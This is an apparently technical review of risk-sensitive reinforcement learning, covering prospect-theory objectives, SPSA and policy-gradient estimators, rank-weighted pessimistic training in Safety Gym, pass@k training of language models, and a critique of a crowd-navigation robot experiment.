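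Jie and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the batch grows, but convergence can be slow. To keep the error of an ordinary average below $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a weighting function as steep near 0 and 1 as the usual one, their bound on the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2/\eta}$. At $\eta = 0.61$, halving the error can take almost ten times as many episodes, compared with four times for an ordinary average. They also show that no estimator can improve on this rate for all weighting functions of the same steepness. When returns take only a few values, as in the two-route example, the number of episodes again grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and it also depends on how steep the function is at the probabilities that occur.

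### Simultaneous perturbation

To train an agent on its CPT value, an algorithm must estimate that value and also work out how to change the policy to increase it. For the second step, Prashanth and colleagues use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall introduced in 1992. SPSA changes all the policy's parameters at once, so it needs two batches of episodes however many parameters there are. Changing one parameter at a time would take two batches for each.

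The algorithm draws a random sign $\Delta_k$, +1 or −1, for each parameter. It runs one batch of episodes with the parameters at $\theta + \delta\Delta$ and another at $\theta - \delta\Delta$, where $\delta$ is a small step. The estimated slope for parameter $k$ is

$$\hat g_k = \frac{\hat C(\theta + \delta\Delta) - \hat C(\theta - \delta\Delta)}{2\delta\,\Delta_k}$$

where $\hat C$ is the estimated CPT value. The algorithm then moves all the parameters in the direction of these slopes and draws new signs.

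Suppose a policy has two parameters, and its CPT value rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. If SPSA perturbs both parameters with a positive sign, the effects add up and it estimates a slope of 4 for each. If only the second sign is negative, the effects partly cancel and the estimated slopes are 2 and −2. These estimates average to the correct slopes, 3 and 1, but each single estimate also contains the other parameter's effect.

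With $d$ parameters, each estimated slope includes the effects of the other $d - 1$, with random signs. The squared error, summed over all the parameters, is about $d - 1$ times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging over $M$ independent sets of signs divides this by $M$. Errors in the CPT estimates, magnified by the division by $2\delta$, add further noise that affects every parameter equally.

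That division also explains why the convergence proof requires more and more episodes per update. The step $\delta$ has to shrink during training for the slopes to become exact, but the bias of the CPT estimates is divided by $\delta$. Jie and colleagues therefore increase the number of episodes quickly enough for the bias to vanish faster than $\delta$. Under this condition, the parameters converge to a point where no small change improves the CPT value, or to the edge of the range the designer allows.

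They also propose a gradient-free method. It samples sets of parameters from a probability distribution, estimates the CPT value of each, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. In theory this finds the global optimum, but searching the whole parameter space by sampling would take a lot of computation for a large network.

### Retraining only the last layer

Prashanth and colleagues tested their method on traffic lights, using a policy with few parameters. In 2021, Markowitz and colleagues developed a two-stage method for deep networks.

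The first stage trained the whole network on expected reward with PPO until it stopped improving. The network received the last four greyscale frames of the crowd. Three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images, and one further layer turned these frames into 512 numbers, called features. The last layer computed a score for each of 33 possible movements as a weighted sum of the features.

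In the second stage, they froze everything below the last layer, reset that layer to small random values, and retrained it with SPSA for 1,500 updates. Each update averaged the slopes estimated from several random sets of signs and passed the result to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. They retrained agents on average return and on CVaR in the same way, so all three agents shared the same frozen features. In the simulated crowd, the CPT agent reached its goal somewhat more often than the other two.

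The layer sizes explain this split. The last layer has about 17,000 of the network's 1.7 million parameters, or roughly 1%. With a single set of signs, the error in the SPSA gradient estimate would be about 1,300 times as long as the gradient itself for the full network, and still about 130 times as long for the last layer alone.

Freezing limits what the second stage can learn. If two situations have the same features, the last layer has to treat them the same, even if one is more dangerous. Expected-reward training may not preserve a distinction that hardly affects the average return, although it might matter under CPT. The features were also learned from situations that the expected-reward agent encountered. A more careful robot might spend its time in different situations, such as waiting at the edge of a dense group, where the features may be less informative.

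The best action under CPT can depend on the reward already collected, which in this task includes a small penalty for every time step. The four input frames show the robot's position and recent movement but not how long it has been travelling, so retraining the last layer can't make the policy depend on elapsed time.

Markowitz and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer was sufficient for their experiments, and they suggest retraining the last two for more flexibility. This would relax the first limitation, but the second-to-last layer, which produces the features, contains most of the network's parameters. Retraining both layers would raise the number of retrained parameters to about 1.6 million and increase SPSA's error relative to the gradient about tenfold.

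### A policy gradient for CPT

SPSA treats the policy as a black box, although the designer knows exactly how each parameter affects the probability of each action. Ordinary policy gradients use this knowledge, and Lepel and Barakat extend them to CPT:

$$\nabla\, \text{CPT}(\theta) = E\left[\varphi(R) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the return of the episode and $h_t$ is everything that has happened in it before step $t$. The only difference from the formula for the average return is the multiplier, which for a gain is

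$$\varphi(R) = \int_0^{u(R)} w^{+\prime}\big(P(u(Z) > z)\big)\, dz$$

where $w^{+\prime}$ is the slope of the weighting function and $Z$ is the return of a random episode under the current policy. For a loss, the formula uses $w^-$ and the size of the loss, and the result is negative.

The multiplier $\varphi(R)$ is the credit an episode receives, and it measures how much the CPT value would rise if episodes with return $R$ became slightly more likely. The gain part of the CPT value adds up, over all utility levels $z$, the probability of exceeding $z$ after weighting by $w^+$. An episode with utility $u(R)$ contributes to that probability at every level below $u(R)$, so making the episode more likely raises the probability at each of those levels. The slope of $w^+$ determines how much the weighted probability rises. The proof follows the same steps and then rewrites the gradient of each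 episode's probability as in the ordinary formula.

In the two-route example, suppose the robot picks either route with probability 0.5 and the reference point is 0.5.

| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Credit $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast crossing | 45% | 0.347 | 0.445 |
| Slow crossing | 49.5% | 0.188 | 0.365 |
| Crash | 5.5% | −1.005 | −1.334 |

Crossing safely earns most of the credit, and crossing fast adds little. A slow crossing gets almost twice its utility as credit, because 94.5% of episodes exceed each utility level up to 0.188, and $w^+$ has a slope of 1.94 at that probability. A fast crossing gets the same credit for its first 0.188 of utility. Only 45% of episodes exceed the levels above that, where the slope is about 0.5, so the rest of its utility earns about half credit.

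Raising the single parameter $\theta$ used earlier makes the direct route more likely. The average update to $\theta$ is −0.020, so the robot shifts towards the detour. With the same utilities but unweighted probabilities, the average update would be +0.009, and the robot would shift towards the direct route.

When both weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged, the slope is always 1 and the credit is the utility, so the formula becomes the ordinary policy gradient for expected utility. For distortion risk measures, it reduces to a policy gradient that Nithia Vijayan and L.A. Prashanth had already derived.

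### Running the algorithm

The credit depends on the outcome distribution, so the algorithm must estimate that distribution at every update. It runs one batch of episodes to estimate the gradient and another to estimate the distribution, although Lepel and Barakat's code uses a single batch for both. It sorts the returns of the second batch and converts them to utilities.

For each episode in the first batch that ends in a gain, the algorithm takes the sorted utilities from the reference point up to that episode's own utility. It multiplies each gap between neighbouring utilities by the slope of $w^+$ at the fraction of episodes above the gap, and adds the results to get the episode's credit. It handles losses the same way in the other direction. The algorithm then multiplies each episode's credit by the sum of its gradient directions, averages over the batch, and takes a step. The only extra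 work compared with an ordinary policy gradient is the sorting and adding.

The theorem requires a weighting function with a bounded slope, but the usual one, Tversky and Kahneman's, is infinitely steep at 0 and 1. The best episode in a batch would get infinite credit, because its credit depends on the slope at 0. Lepel and Barakat mostly use weighting functions made of a few straight segments, which make the credit easy to calculate. These functions can still strongly overweight rare events, as the one did in the earlier example where the best policy mixed two actions.

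They used that example to test how batch size affects what the agent learns. The best policy takes the certain reward 80% of the time and gambles otherwise. Over 100 training runs for each batch size, the learned probability of taking the certain reward approached 80% as batches grew, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. With small batches, the agent gambled too often, which shows that the bias of small samples carries over to the policy gradient.

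### Comparison with SPSA

Lepel and Barakat compared their algorithm with SPSA on square grids with 3, 5 and 9 cells per side. The agent started in a corner and had to reach the diagonal, where every cell gave the same average reward but the risk varied. The centre cell's reward was fixed. Each step reduced the total reward by one divided by the side length, so crossing a larger grid didn't bring a larger penalty. The policy was a table of probabilities for the four directions in each cell. The researchers tuned the step sizes of both algorithms.

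In ten runs at each grid size, SPSA did worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient was largely unaffected. This was expected, but the test is small. The tables have 36, 100 and 324 entries, and even the largest has only about 2% as many parameters as the last layer that Markowitz and colleagues retrained with SPSA.

A theoretical result suggests that the advantage should grow with the size of the network. To estimate the gradient to within $\varepsilon$, the policy gradient needs a number of episodes proportional to

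$$\frac{H^2 \ln(2d/\delta')}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\delta'$ is the accepted probability of a larger error. The number also increases with the range of the utilities and the curvature of the weighting function. Going from 17,000 parameters to 1.7 million would raise the requirement by only about a third at $\delta' = 0.05$. This assumes a fixed limit on how strongly the parameters can affect the log-probability of an action, and a larger network may have a higher limit.

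The proof has a flaw that looks repairable. Both the printed algorithm and the proof multiply a single credit by the average of all the gradient directions, when they should multiply each episode's directions by that episode's credit. In a large batch that average tends to zero for any policy, so the product can't be the gradient in the theorem. The proof's inequalities should also apply to the correct product, which would preserve the logarithmic dependence on $d$.

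Lepel and Barakat also applied the method to neural networks. In one task, the agent decided how much electricity to buy or sell over 24 hours for a home with solar panels and a battery. They trained it with a risk-averse, a neutral and a risk-seeking weighting function and ran each policy 10,000 times. The risk-averse agent kept more electricity in the battery until the end of the day, and its worst episodes were better than those of the other two agents. The risk-seeking agent sold heavily when prices peaked in the afternoon, at the risk of having to buy electricity back at night, and had the best top episodes. The neutral agent had the highest average. Lepel and Barakat did not compare the method with SPSA in this experiment.

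### What convergence leaves open

Lepel and Barakat prove that their algorithm converges to stationary points, where the gradient is zero, if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the parameters stay bounded. A stationary point can be the best policy, a merely local optimum, or a point from which the CPT value rises in some directions and falls in others.

The two-route example has a poor local optimum. With the reference point at 0.5, a robot that starts out taking the direct route more than about 89% of the time learns to always take it, which gives a CPT value of 0.076. A robot that starts with a lower probability learns to take the detour in all but 2 or 3% of episodes, which gives a CPT value of 0.138. It still takes the direct route occasionally because the usual weighting function greatly inflates a very small chance of a fast crossing.

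Something similar happened in one of Lepel and Barakat's experiments, in which a car drove across a city grid with congested central roads. The best route for expected reward was also a local optimum for a strongly risk-averse CPT objective. Because this route was shorter, the agent was more likely to find it by chance, and training sometimes got stuck there. To make the agent explore more, they added a bonus for random actions that shrank over time. On a larger grid, they also started with a few steps of expected-reward training, which sped up learning and helped the agent avoid some other poor solutions.

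As with CVaR, comparing the scores of agents trained from several starting policies can reveal a training failure. Here the score is each agent's CPT value, measured on a large set of new episodes.

### Larger models

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues used prospect theory, without its probability weighting, to fine-tune large language models on human feedback. Two papers from 2026 include CPT in learning but study small problems. In *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory*, players judge their random rewards by CPT value and learn which partners to match with. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, agents playing repeated games estimate the payoffs of their strategies and choose by prospect value.

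The closest work at a larger scale is *OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The method draws $k$ episodes, sorts them by reward and maximises a weighted sum, with a fixed weight for each rank. Its gradient estimate is correct on average for any $k$ and any weights. Parmas, Kim and colleagues used it to train language models on mathematics problems. The sorting and weighting took about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000.

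*OrderGrad* has no reference point or loss aversion, so it doesn't maximise a CPT value. But like *OrderGrad*, the CPT estimator assigns fixed weights to ranks, with one set for the utilities of gains and another for those of losses. In principle, *OrderGrad* could handle each set separately and subtract the result for losses from the result for gains. It would need only differences between values of the weighting function, so the function's infinite slope at 0 would no longer matter.

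The size of $k$ would still matter, because the gradient would be correct for the average $k$-episode estimate, not for the CPT value. At $k = 4$, the objective would rate the direct route above the detour, as in the earlier example. When Parmas and colleagues used their method to approximate CVaR, they found a similar trade-off, with a larger $k$ reducing the bias but making the gradient noisier.

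## Weighting episodes by rank: pessimistic and optimistic training

CVaR training learns only from the worst episodes of a batch. A less extreme option keeps every episode but gives the bad ones more weight. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots this way in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*. Their method developed from CPT, but most of their agents use plain returns, with no reference point or loss aversion, and change only how much weight each episode gets based on its rank.

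The algorithm collects $N$ complete episodes and sorts them from worst ($i = 1$) to best ($i = N$). In its basic form, it estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\,(R_i - b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}), \qquad W_i \propto w'\!\left(\tfrac{i}{N}\right) + w'\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{N}\right)$$

where $R_i$ is the return, $b$ is a baseline such as the average return of the batch, and $w'$ is the slope of a weighting function $w$. The value $w(p)$ is the total weight of the worst fraction $p$ of episodes, so episodes count for more where $w$ is steep.

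### The Wang weighting

The main weighting function in these experiments is one that Shaun Wang proposed in 2000 for pricing financial and insurance risks:

$$w(p) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \eta_W\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. The weighting function converts a rank into a position on the bell curve, adds $\eta_W$ and converts the result back. For the worst fifth of episodes, $\Phi^{-1}(0.2)$ is −0.84. With $\eta_W = 0.5$, this becomes −0.34, and $\Phi(-0.34)$ is about 0.37, so the worst fifth gets about 37% of the weight. If returns follow a bell curve, the reweighted average is the ordinary average minus $\eta_W$ standard deviations.

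A positive $\eta_W$ is pessimistic and a negative one optimistic. In a batch of five episodes, the weights are:

| Episode | Expected reward | Pessimistic, $\eta_W$ = 0.5 | Optimistic, $\eta_W$ = −0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 20% | 36.6% | 9.0% | 50% |
| Second worst | 20% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 50% |
| Middle | 20% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Second best | 20% | 13.6% | 23.1% | 0% |
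| Best | 20% | 9.0% | 36.6% | 0% |

These figures use the average slope over each episode's share of the ranks, because the Wang function is infinitely steep at one end.

CVaR gives the two worst episodes equal weight and the other three none. The pessimistic weighting avoids blindness to success because it declines gradually from the worst episode to the best, so even the best episode affects the policy.

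In the two-route example, the direct route scores 0.648 under the pessimistic objective and the detour scores 0.631, so the robot still drives through the crowd. The crash probability on the direct route is 10%, and the robot would switch to the detour if it rose above about 11%. It would switch above about 22% under expected reward and about 39% under the optimistic objective.

### Why the gradient is only approximate

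The training rule uses only the slope at an episode's own rank, so it doesn't follow the exact gradient of the reweighted average. Vijayan and Prashanth L.A. (2021) derived that gradient in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*. In it, as in the CPT policy gradient, an episode's multiplier adds up the slopes at all returns below its own, because making one episode more likely also shifts the ranks of the others.

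Markowitz and colleagues drop the terms that connect different episodes, arguing that the terms average to zero because the episodes are independent. But sorting the batch makes the episodes dependent, so they matter whenever the weights are unequal.

Suppose the robot in the two-route example initially chooses each route with probability 0.5. With $\eta_W = 0.5$, the exact gradient raises $\theta$ by 0.004, making the direct route more likely. The simpler rule, with the average return as its baseline, lowers $\theta$ by 0.007, making it less likely. With a baseline above about 0.75, the simpler rule would also raise $\theta$. The choice of baseline shouldn't affect the direction of an exact gradient. The robot experiments therefore test a pessimistic training rule that can be more cautious than the objective behind it.

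### The Safety Gym experiments

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. A robot has 1,000 time steps to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a series of places. Goal and obstacle positions change randomly between episodes. Markowitz and colleagues used two robots, Point and Car, on the most cluttered version of each task, which made six environments. They trained each agent with five random seeds and 30 episodes per batch. In a batch of that size, the pessimistic weighting gives the worst episode about 9% of the weight and the best about 1%.

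Safety Gym records adverse events, such as contact with an obstacle, as costs. In the main experiments, the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each time step with a cost. They compared four objectives in three of the environments. The CPT agents used a reference point of 10 and Tversky and Kahneman's values for the utility curve. The table gives average returns over 1,000 test episodes per seed, with the penalties subtracted.

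| Training objective | Point, goals | Car, buttons | Point, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 15.6 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| CPT | 15.2 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Optimistic | 11.0 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Pessimistic | 17.9 | 16.7 | 9.3 |

The pessimistic agents had the highest average return in all three environments and also incurred lower costs. CPT made little difference to the average return.

Markowitz and colleagues then compared their method with standard PPO and with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a related algorithm, in all six environments. With $\eta_W = 0.5$, the pessimistic agents had higher total reward and lower cost than the PPO and TRPO agents in five environments. In the sixth, they did so with a milder weighting of 0.25. This comparison isolates the effect of the objective less well than the earlier one between objectives, because the new method also limits the size of policy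 updates slightly differently from PPO, and the researchers found that their way of limiting updates worked better.

**With a limit on cost.** A fixed penalty requires the designer to decide in advance how many points a collision is worth. A constrained version, CRiSP (Constrained, Risk-Sensitive Proximal policy optimisation), instead takes a limit $d$ on the average cost per episode and learns the penalty $\lambda$:

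$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha_\lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

Here $J_C$ is the current average cost and $\alpha_\lambda$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The researchers set the limit at half the cost of an agent trained without any penalty. At that cost, the pessimistic agents collected more positive reward than agents trained with three other constrained methods in every environment. The limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out an occasional episode with many collisions.

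### Why pessimism can raise the average

In Safety Gym, the expected-reward agents had a lower average return than pessimistic agents with the same network. The expected-reward agents were trained to maximise average return, so they had not found the best policy for their own objective.

The optimistic agents also fell short on the optimistic measure they had trained on, scoring 14.0 on the goal task while the pessimistic agents scored 20.2. The pessimistic agents had the best score on all four measures in all three environments, so their advantage came from better training rather than a different trade-off between good and bad episodes.

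One explanation is exploration. The robots draw each control signal from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and training adjusts both. For an action $a$, the update to $\sigma$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right) A$$

where the advantage $A$ is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. About 68% of actions fall within one standard deviation of the mean, where the bracket is negative. If such an action goes well, $\sigma$ shrinks and the robot tries fewer alternatives. If it goes badly, $\sigma$ grows. Pessimistic weighting emphasises episodes with more bad surprises, so $\sigma$ shrinks more slowly and the agent is less likely to settle early on a mediocre strategy.

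Measurements supported this account, as the pessimistic policies had higher entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over actions. But entropy can't be the whole explanation, because one of the constrained methods, FOCOPS, had even higher entropy but collected less reward.

Markowitz and colleagues think attention to weak spots also matters. When the agent learns to handle a situation that used to cause bad episodes, those episodes move up the ranking and others take their place at the bottom. Under optimistic weighting, the best episodes get the most attention and tend to stay the best, while the agent neglects everything else.

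A small multi-task test fits this explanation. The researchers trained one agent on ten families of robot-arm tasks with $\eta_W = 0.75$ and ranked episodes from all the tasks together, so the tasks it did worst on got the most weight. Across three random seeds, the agent clearly outperformed PPO trained on the same tasks.

Pessimism helps only up to a point. In the one environment where the researchers varied $\eta_W$ widely, rewards were similar over a broad range around 0.5 but fell at higher values, where the agent gave too little weight to good outcomes.

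### Risk-seeking training of language models

Several studies from 2025 seem to support the opposite conclusion. They train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each answer is an episode, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

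Ordinary training maximises pass@1 and often makes a model repeat a few familiar solutions, so pass@k improves little or even falls. Training on pass@k rewards the best of $k$ attempts. For a single prompt, this weighting is strongly optimistic, with $w(p) = p^k$. At $k = 8$, the best fifth of answers gets 83% of the weight, compared with 37% under the optimistic Wang weighting.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, found that pass@k training kept entropy high, while entropy fell under pass@1 training. The model also gave more varied answers to questions it got wrong. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on a collection of puzzles, with these pass@1 results:

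| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Pass@1 | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 44.5% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% | 46.8% |

The smaller model benefited greatly from starting with pass@k, even when it had only one attempt per puzzle. The larger model gained little.

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used exponential utility with a positive $\beta$, which is risk-seeking. Its first demonstration was a bandit problem with 100 arms. The policy started concentrated on an arm with a reward of 0.6, while the best arm gave 1. Expected-reward training stayed at 0.6, but training with a $\beta$ of 4 or more found the best arm. Very large values of $\beta$ slowed learning.

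On mathematics problems, their method raised pass@32 by an average of about four percentage points over GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method for language models. Pass@1 stayed about the same or improved.

A risk-seeking objective is the right one for tasks where only the best result matters. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses exponential utility to search for the best solution to a problem, such as the fastest version of a piece of code. This reasoning doesn't extend to a robot crossing a crowd, because its failed attempts can't be discarded.

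### Hard prompts and bad episodes

The two sets of results conflict less than their labels suggest. When every reward is 0 or 1, the gradient of pass@k for one prompt is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of answering that prompt correctly. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that this is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a number. Pass@k training therefore pushes the model in the same direction on each prompt but changes how much each prompt counts. At $k = 8$, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time gets about 60 times the weight of one it solves half the time.

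Pass@k training is thus optimistic about the attempts at one prompt but pessimistic across prompts, because it gives the most weight to prompts where the model does worst. Jiang and colleagues' exponential objective has a similar but milder effect. At $\beta = 2$, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets about four times the weight of one with a 90% success rate.

CVaR applied separately to each prompt would do the opposite. At α = 0.25, a prompt would have no effect on training until the model solved it more than 75% of the time.

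In Safety Gym, the ranking combines episodes from many different layouts. The worst episodes probably come more often from difficult layouts, so pessimistic weighting also shifts training towards those layouts. Optimistic weighting favors easy layouts, where a high return may owe more to luck than to skill. Pass@k training avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test with language models in *RiskPO*. They grouped questions into bundles of five and ranked the bundles by total score. Their pessimistic objective gave extra weight to the worst 20% of bundles and ignored the best 20%. Average pass@1 on six difficult mathematics benchmarks was 46.7% with this objective and 40.4% with GRPO.

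They also tried the optimistic version on easier problems. It was ahead for the first 50 training steps, but its entropy dropped sharply and its accuracy levelled off at 54%, while the pessimistic version reached 56%. So when the ranking covers different questions, optimism narrows a language model's policy much as it did for the robots.

Learning from failures may matter in both settings. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one model only on its wrong answers and another only on its correct ones. Penalising a wrong answer spreads its probability over alternatives that were already likely under the model. Rewarding a correct answer lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including other correct solutions. The model trained on wrong answers kept almost all its entropy and improved on pass@k. The model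 trained on correct answers improved on pass@1 but, in the main experiment, did worse than the untrained model when given more than eight attempts.

This helps explain why a risk-seeking objective alone isn't enough to maintain exploration. Jiang and colleagues tested an earlier pass@k method whose multipliers were never negative, so it could not directly penalise wrong answers. The policy's entropy collapsed, and its average pass@1 was 16.7%, compared with 21.4% for GRPO.

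More entropy isn't always better. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) improved both pass@1 and pass@k by encouraging variety among correct answers and discouraging it among wrong ones.

Concentrating training on the worst cases can also lower the average. Barakat and colleagues trained a small model on pass@8 for 500 steps. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changes that help with hard prompts can make it worse at easier ones. During training, the gradients of pass@1 and pass@8 went from nearly unrelated to pointing in partly opposite directions. In Safety Gym, by contrast, the average rose as the worst episodes improved, which suggests that what the robots learned from difficult layouts also helped in easier ones.

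## A crowd navigation experiment with three objectives

In 2021, Markowitz and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd under three separate objectives: average return (an agent they call AVG), CPT value, and CVaR at α = 0.25. They wanted to see how each objective affects the trade-off between safety and speed. In their workshop slides, they define risk in this task as how readily the robot accepts a chance of collision to move faster.

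### The task

The crowd comes from CrowdSim, a simulator introduced in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Its pedestrians avoid each other using a rule called ORCA, which assumes that both sides of a possible collision will give way. In the 2021 experiment, the pedestrians couldn't see the robot, so the robot had to do all the avoiding.

The robot starts at a random point on a circle, with its goal on the opposite side, 10 units away (presumably metres, since speeds are in metres per second). Ten pedestrians walk around a walled area and head for a new destination whenever they reach the last one. The robot can stand still or move in one of eight directions at one of four speeds, which makes 33 possible motions. Its top speed is 1 metre per second, the same as the pedestrians' preferred speed. Its input is four greyscale frames, each 126 by 126 pixels.

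An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits a pedestrian or runs out of time. The robot gains reward for progress towards the goal and loses reward as time passes. There is no separate penalty for a collision, so a robot that crashes loses only the reward it could still have earned.

The original task was easier. Chen, Liu and colleagues gave their robot the position, velocity and size of every pedestrian, and let it imitate 3,000 demonstrations before it learned by trial and error. Their two best robots completed all 500 test crossings among pedestrians who couldn't see them. A robot that followed ORCA completed only 43%, because it relied on the pedestrians to give way. Markowitz and colleagues chose conditions in which the robot couldn't always avoid a collision, so that differences between the objectives would show.

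### Training and testing

The three agents differed only in the retrained last layer of their network. The researchers set α at 0.25 instead of the more common 0.05 so that the CVaR objective would cover a wider range of episodes.

The CPT agent needed a reference point, and Markowitz and colleagues let it vary with the robot's progress $p$ at the end of the episode:

$$x_0 = 0.5 - 0.3 \times \frac{p}{10}$$

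The 0.5 is the reward for getting halfway to the goal. The other term allows the robot more time the further it gets. A robot that reaches the goal is judged against a return of 0.2, one that stops halfway against 0.35, and one that makes no progress against 0.5. The purpose was to keep the agent from getting too much credit for short episodes in which it ran into someone.

Each agent then made 5,000 test crossings among 10 pedestrians. The researchers repeated the test with 11 to 15 pedestrians, more than in training. They used a different random seed for each crossing but the same set of seeds in every test.

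### Results with 10 pedestrians

| | CVaR | AVG | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.262 | 0.418 | 0.432 |
| Median return | 0.260 | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| 1% quantile of return | −0.029 | −0.172 | −0.085 |
| Reached the goal | 2.8% | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| Average progress, out of 10 | 4.35 | 6.23 | 6.63 |
| Average duration | 8.61 | 10.26 | 11.52 |
| Average speed towards the goal | 0.617 | 0.661 | 0.631 |

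The CPT agent had the highest average and median return and reached the goal most often. The AVG agent was the fastest. The CVaR agent had the best 1% quantile but almost never reached the goal.

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the CPT agent gives up a little speed for more reliable progress. It had fewer poor episodes than the AVG agent, but its best episodes were slightly worse. They attribute this mainly to the utility curve, which penalizes moderate losses more than the average does and rewards the very best returns slightly less. They think probability weighting may also have played a small role.

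This is mostly accurate as a description of these two agents. Dividing each agent's failure rate by its average progress gives 1.13 failures per 10 units of progress for AVG and 0.99 for CPT. The CPT agent was also about 5% slower, a difference far larger than the standard errors. Its extra progress raised its average return by about 0.040, and the extra time lowered it by about 0.025.

It is less clear that the CPT agent did better because it was slower. The speed in the table is the distance gained towards the goal divided by the time taken, so a robot that waits for a gap can have the same speed as one that drives around a group at full speed. Low speed also doesn't guarantee safety. The CVaR agent was the slowest of the three, and it failed 2.23 times per 10 units of progress, about twice as often as the others.

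### Objective or training?

The CPT agent's average return was 0.014 higher than that of the agent trained to maximise average return. Each average has a standard error of 0.003. If the two sets of test crossings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0042, so the difference is a little over three standard errors.

The evidence for a gap between these two agents is probably stronger than that. The pedestrians ignore the robot, so the same seed should produce the same crowd for either agent, and an easy crowd should help both. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that shared seeds can make results positively correlated, which makes the estimate of their difference more precise. The CrowdSim paper doesn't report the correlation, but if it were 0.5, the gap would be nearly five standard errors.

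Both agents have the same frozen layers, so the AVG agent could have had the same last layer as the CPT agent and scored higher on its own objective. Its training therefore stopped short of the best policy available to it. A fully trained AVG agent would have an average return of at least 0.432 and might cross the crowd as carefully as the CPT agent did. The comparison mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of imperfect training.

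The published test results cover only the three retrained agents. It would have been useful to also test the network before retraining, with the last layer it had learned from PPO. If that agent had scored well above 0.418, the retraining probably hurt performance.

The moving reference point is another complication. The return is 0.1 for each unit of progress minus 0.02 for each unit of time $t$, so the amount by which it exceeds the reference point is

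$$0.1p - 0.02t - x_0 = 0.13p - 0.02t - 0.5$$

The CPT agent was thus trained as if progress were worth 30% more than it was for the other two agents. That gives it a reason to spend more time avoiding collisions even without loss aversion or probability weighting. To isolate the effect of CPT, the researchers could have trained another agent on the average of this adjusted return.

### Did the CVaR agent maximise CVaR?

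Markowitz and colleagues write that the CVaR agent couldn't compete with the others except at the very bottom of the distribution. Comparing the three agents' CVaR would help show whether the objective or the training was at fault, but they don't report those values.

The standard errors allow a rough guess. Multiplied by the square root of 5,000, they give standard deviations of about 0.14 for the CVaR agent's returns and 0.21 for those of the other two. If the returns followed a bell curve, CVaR at α = 0.25 would be the average minus 1.27 standard deviations:

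| Agent | Estimated CVaR at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.08 |
| AVG | 0.15 |
| CPT | 0.16 |

By this estimate, the CVaR agent did worst on the measure it was trained to maximise. But the estimate is unreliable, because the published standard errors have only one significant digit and the AVG agent's 1% quantile is well below what a normal distribution would give. The AVG agent's true CVaR may therefore be lower than 0.15.

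A training failure would not be surprising, because blindness to success can also affect SPSA. If a change to the last layer improved only the better episodes, a CVaR estimate based on the worst quarter of the batch would not change. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against CVaR as an objective for crossing a crowd.

### One training run per objective

The standard errors in the study measure how much returns vary between test crossings for a trained network. They don't measure how different the network would be if the researchers trained it again. Running more test crossings would give a better picture only of the network already trained. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an agent, which is a single learner, from an algorithm, which can produce many different agents. They compare this to studying rats in a maze,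 where nobody would judge a whole species by one animal.

The CrowdSim paper reports no repeated training runs, so its results show that one CPT agent beat one AVG agent, but not that CPT training usually beats training on average return.

Repeated training runs can differ a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same algorithm on a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that someone using a statistical test would have concluded they came from different methods.

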